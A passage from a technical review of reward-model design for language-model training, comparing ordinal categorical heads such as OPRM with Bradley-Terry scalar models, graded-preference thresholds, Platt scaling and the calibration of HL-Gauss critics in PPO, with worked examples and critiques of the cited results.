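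$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sum_{i} p_c(i) \sum_{j<i} p_r(j)$$

Here $p_c(i)$ and $p_r(j)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to bin $i$ for the chosen response and bin $j$ for the rejected one. For the three-bin example, multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives nine possible outcomes:

| | Rejected draws 1 (0.3) | Rejected draws 2 (0.5) | Rejected draws 3 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
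| Chosen draws 1 (0.1) | 0.03 tie | 0.05 loss | 0.02 loss |
| Chosen draws 2 (0.3) | 0.09 win | 0.15 tie | 0.06 loss |
| Chosen draws 3 (0.6) | 0.18 win | 0.30 win | 0.12 tie |

The chosen response wins with probability 0.57, ties with probability 0.30 and loses with probability 0.13. The training loss is −log 0.57, or 0.56.

Training reduces the loss by moving the chosen response's probability to higher bins and the rejected response's probability to lower ones. Moving 0.1 of the chosen response's probability from bin 2 to bin 3 raises the chance of a win from 0.57 to 0.62. The gain of 0.05 is the amount moved times the rejected response's probability of 0.5 on bin 2, because ties on bin 2 become wins. In general, moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the chosen response's probability from bin $k$ to bin $k+1$ adds $\varepsilon\, p_r(k)$ to the chance of a win.

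The OPRM paper proves that such a move never hurts, but its conclusion that training drives chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom is too strong. The gain is zero wherever the rejected response has no probability. If the chosen response is certain to score 6 and the rejected one is certain to score 5, the chance of a win is already 1, so this pair gives no reason to move either score. Any further pressure must come from other comparisons involving similar responses.

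The bins are the digits 1 to 9. The model's prompt contains the grading criteria and the response, and ends with "Score:". The scale stops at 9 because most language models split 10 into two tokens, so using it would require more than one pass through the network.

### Bradley-Terry as a special case

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same idea if scores are continuous. Suppose each response has a fixed quality $r$, and every draw adds random noise to it. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, then the difference $D$ between the two draws has a logistic distribution centred on $\mu = r_c - r_r$. The probability that $D$ is at most $d$ is $1/(1+e^{-(d-\mu)})$. The chosen response wins when $D$ is above zero, so

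$$P(D > 0) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{\mu}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a scalar reward model trained with it can be read as predicting a distribution for each response, but these distributions all have the same shape and width and differ only in position. OPRM can also vary the shape. For a joke that half of raters find offensive, for example, it could put high probability at both ends of the scale.

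The derivation applies to continuous scores on an unbounded scale. OPRM can't reproduce Bradley-Terry exactly because its nine bins limit the range of scores, while Gumbel noise is unbounded, and because binned scores often tie, which has zero probability with continuous scores.

### Ties and the shape of the distribution

OPRM's loss counts every tie as an error, which causes trouble when two responses are equally good. Suppose half of raters choose A and half choose B. The average loss is

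$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(B \succ A)$$

A Bradley-Terry model reaches the minimum of 0.69 by giving both responses the same score, whatever that score is. With OPRM's loss and three bins, the result depends on the shapes of the two distributions:

| Probabilities for A | Probabilities for B | A wins | Tie | B wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 2.38 |
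| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first row is the sensible output if both responses are clearly average, but it has by far the highest loss. Spreading the probability evenly over the bins more than halves the loss. Interleaving the two distributions reaches the minimum, even though B's distribution then implies that B is either terrible or excellent. More bins help, with two even distributions over nine bins having a loss of 0.81, but two confident, identical distributions still have a high loss. A wide distribution from this model may therefore result from avoiding ties rather than from disagreement or ignorance.

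Counting each tie as half a win would remove this bias. Any two identical distributions would then give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss would still not determine the shape of the distributions, because two identical narrow distributions would have the same loss as two identical wide ones.

A second weakness is that the objective uses the order of the bins but not their values. Suppose response A always scores 5, while response B scores 6 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. If we draw a score for each, B's is higher 60% of the time, but its expected score is 4. OPRM is trained on the probability that one response's score is higher than the other's, but it ranks responses by expected score. It would therefore rank A first even after fitting raters' preference for B.

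Preferences can even form a cycle. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point this out for a closely related formula in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Suppose one response scores 2, 4 or 9, a second scores 1, 6 or 8, and a third scores 3, 5 or 7, with equal probabilities. All three have an expected score of 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

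Such conflicts are probably uncommon. Wang and colleagues asked ordinary language models to rate responses from 1 to 9 and compared the two ways of picking a winner on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 response pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, comparing expected scores was 88.0% accurate and comparing random draws 87.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79.3% and 78.9%. But these judges weren't trained with OPRM's loss, which could make oddly shaped score distributions more common.

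### Region flooding tuning

To tie the bins to quality, the OPRM team labels each response as good, normal or bad, and assigns bins 7 to 9 to good responses, 4 to 6 to normal ones and 1 to 3 to bad ones. In the first version of the method, called region tuning, a sampled pair of scores counts as a success only if each score falls in the range for its response's label and the chosen response scores higher.

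If the chosen response is labelled good and the rejected one bad, the chosen response wins for every pair of scores drawn from the labelled ranges. The objective is then the probability that the chosen response scores 7 to 9, multiplied by the probability that the rejected one scores 1 to 3. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the objective is 0.72. It stays at 0.72 if probability shifts from a score of 7 to a score of 9 for the chosen response, so training no longer pushes scores apart within the ranges.

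Region flooding tuning restores that pressure. In a grid of all possible pairs of scores, the pairs that count as successful for a good and a bad response form a square. The method enlarges this square into a triangle, so that a higher score for the chosen response counts for more again. The triangle includes some scores outside the labelled ranges, so the labels strongly influence the scores without strictly limiting them.

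When both responses have the same label, the successful region is already a triangle. For two good responses, it consists of 8 against 7, 9 against 7 and 9 against 8. The labels make the problem with ties worse here because each distribution can spread over only three bins. For two equally good responses with identical distributions, the lowest possible loss rises from 0.81 without labels to 1.10 with them.

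For general data, the team had GPT-4o rate responses on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, averaged the ratings, and converted the averages into the three levels. They then checked maths and coding answers and relabelled the wrong ones as bad. Training can mix labelled and unlabelled comparisons, so only part of the data needs labels.

Experts picked 100 good responses and 100 bad ones. Without the labels, OPRM already scored most of the good ones above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5, probably because its prompt defines 1 to 3 as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good. Adding the labels moved the scores to 7 to 9 for the good responses and 1 to 3 for the bad ones. Region flooding also halved the model's calibration error on RewardBench.

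In one of the paper's examples, two responses both answer a grammar question correctly. A Bradley-Terry model scored them at 0.24 and −1.12, OPRM at 8.08 and 6.76, and OPRM with region flooding at 8.81 and 8.14. Someone who wanted to keep every good response could set a cutoff of 7 for the region-flooding model but would have no obvious cutoff for the Bradley-Terry model.

### OPRM's accuracy

The team trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 examples and tested them on four benchmarks. RewardBench and PPE Preference contain pairs of responses, PPE Correctness has 32 responses per prompt, and RMB mixes pairs with sets of responses. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which did best, and for two of the paper's baselines.

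| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| OPRM-32B | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| OPRM-32B, region flooding | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

OPRM has the best average, but DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model beats the basic version on both PPE benchmarks. These comparisons are weak evidence about the loss because the models also differ in their base network and training data.

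In a more informative test, replacing OPRM's loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter network lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, depending on the benchmark. The swap probably changed the output head as well, because the paper's Bradley-Terry model outputs scores as low as −2.70, which are impossible with bins from 1 to 9. The paper doesn't report the spread between training runs, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

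The fairest test of the labels used role-playing dialogues. Six experts labelled the responses, and a label counted only if at least two agreed on it. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 31,000 labelled examples alone or on those examples plus an equal amount of unlabelled general data. The table gives the average of four measures, such as how often the top-scoring response was a good one.

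| Training method | Uses labels | Role-play data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by the gap in labels | Yes | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | No | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM, region flooding | Yes | 65.4 | 70.2 |

OPRM beat Bradley-Terry by 0.8 and 1.8 points without labels, and by 1.2 and 2.3 points with them. These gains are consistent but modest. The baseline in the second row, which the paper calls Bradley-Terry "with margin", multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 depending on how far apart the two labels are, rather than adding a margin to the score difference as Llama 2 did.

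On general data, region flooding improved results on both PPE benchmarks but reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The team attributes the drop to noisy labels for subjective tasks, where nobody could check GPT-4o's ratings. That explanation doesn't fit the detailed results very well, because nearly all of the drop came from the reasoning category, which fell from 96.7 to 88.4. That category consists of maths and code, for which the team did check the labels.

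The labels alone do not explain the model's accuracy. A plain classifier trained to predict good, normal or bad, with its probabilities averaged into a score, reached a mean of 70.6 on the four benchmarks, compared with 73.9 for region flooding. Removing the flooding step lowered scores on PPE Correctness by 1.0 to 2.9 points. The exact boundaries between the levels made little difference. The mean was 73.8 with ten bins from 0 to 9, only two of them for normal responses.

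OPRM was also faster, scoring a test set in 2.1 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes for the Bradley-Terry model. The speedup comes from existing high-speed inference software, which OPRM can use because it outputs ordinary tokens.

### The mean and the most likely bin

By far the largest effect in OPRM's ablations came from how the team turned the distribution into a score. Taking the most likely bin in place of the mean lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points. The three-level classifier did even worse, falling from 70.6 to 54.3. (The paper's text has this result backwards, but its table is clear.)

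Using the most likely bin as the score discards information. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that many distributions have the same peak and so receive the same score. For bins scored 1, 2 and 3, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 both give a score of 3, although the expected scores are 2.5 and 2.9. PPE Correctness has 32 responses to each prompt, so ties are unavoidable with only nine possible scores.

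The same is true of language models not trained as reward models. Wang and colleagues tested four such models as judges with several kinds of prompt, and the mean was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated each response separately without giving an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

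Ties account for nearly all of this gap. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, which accounts for about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of them, so the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

Even when the judges could use ratings from 1 to 99, their most likely ratings tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama. Rounding the mean rating to a whole number reduced ties to 3% and 7%. A fine scale with a rounded mean is therefore the better choice when scores must be whole numbers.

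The best range for ratings also varies. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared scales with upper limits of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100 in *JudgeMoE*, across 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each scale was the best in at least one combination. The mean score agreed better with human ratings than the most likely score did in most of the valid tests.

The mean helps only if the distribution has some width. In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking for a short explanation before the rating made the distributions much narrower. GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale, and Llama's accuracy with the mean fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. This is probably because the judge generates one line of reasoning, and its rating then doesn't reflect any uncertainty about that reasoning. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and Wang and colleagues tried only one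 way of asking for explanations in each setting.

All of these tests favor fine distinctions, because nearly every pair has a known winner. They can't show whether training a policy on a difference of 0.07 between two equally good responses does harm.

### Ratings against comparisons

The labels in region flooding tuning are coarse ratings. Until late 2024, reward model developers were split between ratings and comparisons, without good evidence for either. OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 3 used Bradley-Terry models, which learn from comparisons, while Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B Reward and ArmoRM used regression to predict ratings. Public datasets didn't allow a fair test of the two approaches because the ratings and comparisons covered different prompts and responses.

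For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia collected new comparisons of responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had rated each response individually. They considered preferences derived from the existing ratings insufficient. A rater who gives two responses a 4 might still prefer one when seeing both together.

This was the first comparison of the two methods on matched data, and it led the researchers to combine them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained with the combination scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 reward models on October 1, 2024. The dataset remained useful after that ranking was out of date, partly because raters had recorded how much better the preferred response was, which let later researchers test methods that use these grades.

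### Thresholds for graded preferences

Developers have mostly used grades to adjust the Bradley-Terry loss. Llama 2's loss subtracts a margin of up to 3 from the score difference, so strong preferences require a larger gap. *HelpSteer2-Preference* multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, which has the same effect as repeating strong preferences in the data. Apple's researchers treated grades as probabilities, so that "significantly better" might mean a 95% chance of being preferred and a weaker grade 75%.

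Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers have to choose all these numbers by hand. They replace them with thresholds that the model learns. The reward model keeps its scalar head, and the thresholds divide the possible score differences into intervals, one for each grade. For seven grades, from −3 (A is significantly worse) to +3 (A is significantly better), there are six thresholds $t_1 < \dots < t_6$. If $s = r_A - r_B$, the probability of the $k$-th lowest grade is

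$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(t_k - s) - \sigma(t_{k-1} - s)$$

with $t_0 = -\infty$ and $t_7 = \infty$. With only two grades and a single threshold at zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the thresholds are −3.5, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3.5, and the model scores A at 1.3 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.9, and the model predicts these probabilities:

| Grade for A | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
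|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the rater's grade. It is 1.05 if the rater chose +1 and 2.67 if the rater chose +3. For a +3, training widens the gap between the two scores and lowers the top threshold. The learned thresholds give score differences a meaning they lack in Bradley-Terry, since a gap above 3.5 corresponds to "significantly better". The scores themselves still have no zero point.

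The method needs a penalty on large thresholds. If every score difference already falls in the right interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds makes the predictions more confident and lowers the loss, so without the penalty the scores and thresholds would grow forever. Afsharrad and colleagues saw this growth when they removed the penalty. They also found that thresholds usually worked better when symmetric around zero, as in the example.

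They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks. The symmetric threshold model had the best average in 7 of the 12 settings, and one of the hand-tuned methods won 4 of the others. This result is decent but not decisive, especially with a single random seed. In a separate test, they randomly shifted some of the training grades up or down by one level. The RewardBench average was 84.3% with the original data, 80.8% with three quarters of the grades shifted, and 84.6% with all of them shifted. More noise can't really have helped, so differences of three or four points between single runs may mean very little.

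The thresholds predict the strength of preferences. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. On the newer HelpSteer3 data, the figures were about 55% and 85%. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the hand-tuned losses. The best of these predicted 16.1% of the HelpSteer2 grades exactly, barely above the 14.3% expected from random guessing among seven grades.

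They conclude that the scores and thresholds have to be learned together. But they fitted the later thresholds to the examples used to train the reward models, where score differences are probably larger than on new examples. Thresholds fitted to new examples might have done much better.

When their threshold model ranked a pair wrongly on RewardBench, it scored the worse response higher by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. They interpret this 87% reduction as better calibration and say it would make the rewards safer for training a policy. However, the penalty on the thresholds also shrinks the scores, while nothing sets the scale of the Bradley-Terry scores. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry scores by 7.6 would produce the same reduction without changing any ranking. The threshold model also made 35% fewer errors, which is a more meaningful result.

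The choice of loss also accounts for only a small part of a reward model's accuracy. The best model in Afsharrad and colleagues' study scored 67.6% on RM-Bench, a benchmark where the differences between responses are subtle, and the same network trained on the same data with the worst loss scored 64.8%. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which released that training data, reports 82.4% for its own reward models.

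## How well calibrated the two kinds of model are

Calibration means something different for each kind of prediction. A reward model can predict which of two responses raters will prefer, or how good a single response is, and a critic predicts whether a partial solution will succeed. Good calibration on one of these predictions doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Few studies compare scalar and categorical heads on the same prediction, and the cleanest comparison, in *Start Classifying*, covers only critics.

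### Predicting which response raters prefer

Benchmarks usually store each pair as a winner and a loser, and computing ECE from the winner's probability alone can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives its favourite an 80% chance in every pair, and the favourite wins 80% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the probability it gives the winner is 0.8 for four fifths of the pairs and 0.2 for the rest. Since the stored winner won every time, the ECE comes out as 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids the problem by counting every pair twice, once in each order with opposite labels, which gives an ECE of zero in this example.

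Scalar models can be well calibrated. In 2022 Anthropic trained reward models with up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons, and plotted how often the higher-scoring response won against the gap in scores. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the win rate closely followed the logistic curve, so the higher-scoring response won about 73% of the time when the gap was 1. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

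These models were calibrated to the preferences of crowdworkers, who agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

Other scalar models have been much less well calibrated. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on summaries similar to its training data. The model picked the better summary 72.3% of the time, with an ECE of 14.5%.

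Part of a model's calibration error may come only from the scale of its scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but can raise a predicted preference probability from 73% to 88%. Dividing the scores by the right constant would correct this part of the error, so a fair comparison of two models should first rescale the scores of both.

A model that is calibrated on pairs can still be miscalibrated when software has to pick the best of several responses. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Raters split evenly on every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model that gives all three responses the same score is calibrated on pairs. Its natural extension to three responses gives each a one-third chance of being a rater's favourite, but no rater puts B first. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning*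 that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on whole rankings, even for the family of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four responses. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for maths and for following exact instructions. They suggest that a small slip can ruin a maths answer, which makes the model's confidence a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. The overall correlation makes heads harder to compare, because a model may have a lower ECE simply because it is more accurate.

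### Assigning a quality level to one response

OPRM, the categorical model from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, shows this pattern. The team tested three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on RewardBench against labels of bad, normal and good.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen2.5 | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| OPRM | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| OPRM with quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

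Training on comparisons reduced the ECE by 60%, and adding quality labels halved the remaining ECE. But all three models output a distribution over the digits 1 to 9, so without a scalar Bradley-Terry baseline, the table can't show that a categorical head is better calibrated than a scalar one. The team could have used a few hundred labelled responses to fit two cutoffs that convert Bradley-Terry scores into levels. A rescaled version of the untuned model would also have been a useful comparison, since a simple correction might have removed much of its error.

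The test also pools the nine scores into three levels. A response with 90% of its probability on 7 and one with 90% on 9 both count as a 90% prediction of "good", although their rewards during training would differ by nearly two points. The ECE of 5.18% is therefore evidence about calibration on the three levels, but not on the scores within them.

GPT-4o also helped produce the training labels and check the test labels, so some of the improvement from the quality labels could come from learning to match GPT-4o's quality ratings. Training on these labels slightly lowered the model's accuracy on pairs from this benchmark, so the model evidently learned what the levels mean without getting better at ranking.

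### Platt scaling

Developers can also calibrate a model after training it. Platt scaling converts a score $s$ into a probability using two constants:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(as + b)$$

The constant $a$ stretches or compresses the scores and $b$ shifts them. Developers fit both constants by maximum likelihood on a small set of labelled examples, often about a hundred. If the model already outputs a probability $p$, then $s$ is its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ leaves the probability unchanged.

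Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used 1,024 labelled maths answers to calibrate two models that judge whether an answer is correct. For an ordinary language model that picks an option letter, they obtained $a = 0.72$ and $b = -0.80$, which lowers a prediction of 0.90 to 0.69 and one of 0.50 to 0.31. The other model was their company's "decision model", built on the same 27-billion-parameter network but trained to give a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Its constants were $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, which lowers 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.50 to 0.36.

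Platt scaling never changes the order of two scores as long as $a$ is positive, so it can correct a model's confidence without making the model any better at telling good responses from bad ones.

It also can't correct for the arbitrary zero point that Bradley-Terry scores have on each question. Suppose the correct and incorrect answers to one question score 5 and 3, while those to another score 2 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the incorrect answer to the first question outscores the correct answer to the second, and no choice of $a$ and $b$ can fix that. When two answers to the same question are compared, the offset cancels and only $a$ matters.

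*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer such as this before using reward scores as confidences, for example to filter unsafe responses. Without one, the confidences can be far from the actual accuracy. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function directly to the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters. On single answers from the PPE benchmark, the resulting probabilities averaged about 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. Calibration with 100 labels reduced the ECE from 0.455 to 0.073.

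### A scalar model against two categorical ones

They then gave all three models the same 100 calibration labels and compared their Brier scores (lower is better) on four benchmarks, averaging over 20 random splits of the data.

| Benchmark | Scalar model (8B) | Decision model (27B) | Ordinary judge (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, single answers | 0.217 | 0.184 | 0.222 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.297 | 0.373 |
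| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.219 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.214 | 0.215 |

(Only figures in the same row are comparable. On the lower three benchmarks, the Brier score apparently adds up the errors over all options, which doubles it when there are two.)

The scalar model scored by far the best on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and the decision model scored best on PPE and JudgeBench. On PPE, each model judged one answer at a time, so the arbitrary offsets probably hurt the scalar model. The offsets can't explain the JudgeBench result, because there the models compared answers to the same question. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the split to training. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on 26 million preference pairs, which resemble the data in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, whereas the decision model is better at judging whether an answer is correct.

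The decision model is also more than three times as large as the scalar one, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the output format. But it does show that a model that outputs probabilities doesn't always give better ones than a scalar model. The ordinary judge outputs a probability for each option and is the same size as the decision model, but the scalar model beat it on all four benchmarks.

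Another experiment suggests that both the head and the rest of the network matter. Agnihotri and Kapoor froze the ordinary judge's network and trained a new head on it with 1,600 labels, which lowered the Brier score on PPE from 0.217 to 0.198. A new head on the decision model's network reached 0.177. A better head therefore accounts for roughly half of the total drop from 0.217 to 0.177, and better features account for the other half.

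### Critics that forecast success

*Start Classifying* comes much closer to isolating the effect of the head and the loss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They kept the policy's loss, the sampling and the optimizer settings the same in every run and changed only how the critic made and learned its predictions. The table gives results on five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem.

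| Critic | Outputs | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 15.88% | 38.48% |
| Two bins (success or failure) | 2 | 15.50% | 45.67% |
| One-hot | 101 | 14.86% | 43.55% |
| Two-hot | 101 | 17.55% | 45.00% |
| HL-Gauss | 101 | 18.74% | 48.06% |

The one-hot result shows that the larger head can't be the whole explanation. Neither can classification, because the two-bin critic also trained with cross-entropy and had slightly lower average accuracy than the squared-error critic. The two-bin run did solve a larger share of problems at least once than the squared-error run, which fell below the untrained model (40.74%) on that measure.

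These runs didn't bootstrap, so the target at every token was the final reward of 0 or 1. The best possible prediction for all five critics, including the squared-error one, was therefore the chance of success, apart from tiny rounding errors. Any advantage of HL-Gauss must come from how well training approaches that prediction.

A tiny improvement on hard problems can greatly increase the percentage of problems solved at least once. If each attempt at a hard problem succeeds with probability 0.001, then 256 attempts have a 23% chance of including a success. With a probability of 0.002, the chance is 40%. The problem sets are also small. On AIME 2024, for example, the increase from 63.3% with squared error to 76.7% with HL-Gauss is a difference of four problems out of 30.

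Average accuracy is steadier, but HL-Gauss's lead over two-hot depends heavily on AIME 2025. HL-Gauss scored 23.8% there, while every other run of the same model, including two with wider bell curves, scored between 17.3% and 19.2%. Without AIME 2025, the averages are 17.5% for HL-Gauss, 17.1% for two-hot and 15.2% for squared error. The table gives one result per method, with no spread between training runs.

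The one-hot result is another reason to suspect substantial noise. If the 101-bin critics shared the range of −0.1 to 1.1, a target of 0 would fall almost exactly at the centre of a bin, so one-hot encoding would barely round it. The two-hot target would differ only by moving 8% of the probability to an adjacent bin, and that change alone is unlikely to have raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

The advantage of HL-Gauss over squared error is better supported because it recurred in other settings. Switching from squared error to HL-Gauss raised average accuracy from 15.3% to 17.2% with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with gains on all five problem sets. Accuracy also rose from 37.5% to 39.2% on maths problems where the model could run code, and from 44.9% to 47.1% on questions where it could search for information. All of these are Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold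 for larger models or other families.

### The calibration of those critics

To measure calibration directly, the researchers took partial solutions to AIME 2024 problems from four points in each attempt and compared the critics' predictions with the success rates of 256 continuations. Compared with squared error, HL-Gauss lowered the Brier score by 19.4%, the ECE by 18.4%, and the largest gap between predicted and actual success rates in any ECE bin by 27.9%.

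Most of the improvement came from partial solutions whose true success rate was above zero but below one half, where the Brier score fell from 0.296 to 0.121. The squared-error critic overestimated the chances of nearly hopeless solutions and underestimated those of nearly certain ones, while HL-Gauss had little bias at either end. Overestimating nearly hopeless solutions shrinks the advantage assigned to their rare successes.

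*Start Classifying* also emphasizes how lopsided the advantages were. By the end of training, failed solutions to AIME 2024 problems had an average advantage of −0.597 with the squared-error critic, and successful ones had +0.227, a ratio of 2.63. With HL-Gauss the averages were −0.466 and +0.458, a ratio of 1.02. Since the advantage here is the final reward minus the prediction, these figures also reveal each critic's average prediction:

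| Training step | Squared error: failures | Squared error: successes | Ratio | HL-Gauss: failures | HL-Gauss: successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 2.63 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

Both critics grew more optimistic during training, and the squared-error critic did so faster. But a ratio of 1 isn't a sign of good calibration in general. If a fraction $p$ of solutions succeed, a calibrated critic's advantages must average zero, so

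$$p\,\bar{A}_{\text{success}} = (1-p)\,\lvert\bar{A}_{\text{failure}}\rvert, \qquad \frac{\lvert\bar{A}_{\text{failure}}\rvert}{\bar{A}_{\text{success}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ratio should be 1 only if half of the solutions succeed. It should be 0.54 at a success rate of 35%, and 2.63 would be correct at 72%. The trained models succeeded in about 35% of AIME 2024 attempts overall, but the averages exclude problems where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, so the correct ratio is unknown.

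Normalization weakens the argument further. PPO implementations commonly subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the asymmetry, although the paper claims that normalization preserves it. With equal numbers of successes and failures, advantages of −0.597 and +0.227 have a mean of −0.185, and subtracting it gives −0.412 and +0.412. After normalization, the ratio of the failure advantage's magnitude to the success advantage's is always $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of successes, whatever the critic predicts.

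Normalization can't remove errors that differ between states, such as values that are too high for hopeless solutions and too low for promising ones. The Brier scores and the measured bias are therefore better evidence for HL-Gauss than the ratio of 2.63. But they were measured on test problems, which weren't used to update the policy, and the critics may have been better calibrated on the training problems.

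One result in the last table also counts against HL-Gauss. At step 300, the squared-error critic's average prediction was 0.18 higher for successes than for failures, compared with 0.08 for HL-Gauss. This could be because each run trains its own policy, so the two critics scored different solutions.

### Calibration as the policy changes

A critic keeps training on the outcomes of the latest solutions, but a reward model usually stays frozen while the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this can cause errors even with unlimited data from the original policy. If the network can't represent human judgement exactly, training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data. Suppose raters prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones after that, but the model can only learn that longer is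 always better or always worse. Trained on answers of 100 to 200 words, it learns that longer is better, and it may be well calibrated in that range. Once the policy writes 600-word answers, the model still scores longer answers higher although raters prefer shorter ones, and more comparisons of short answers won't correct the error.

This argument applies to both kinds of head, but the available measurements don't allow a fair comparison because they come from different models and different kinds of change.

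LeVine and colleagues translated the summaries in their test into French, Spanish and German. The scalar model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, and its ECE rose from 14.5% to 20.0%. Translating only the source texts had less effect on accuracy and lowered the ECE to 10.8%. When the researchers changed random words in the summaries, the model was overconfident at first, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. When they changed many words, its confidence fell to match its accuracy, and the ECE dropped below its original level, but the model was also less accurate than it had been on the unchanged summaries.

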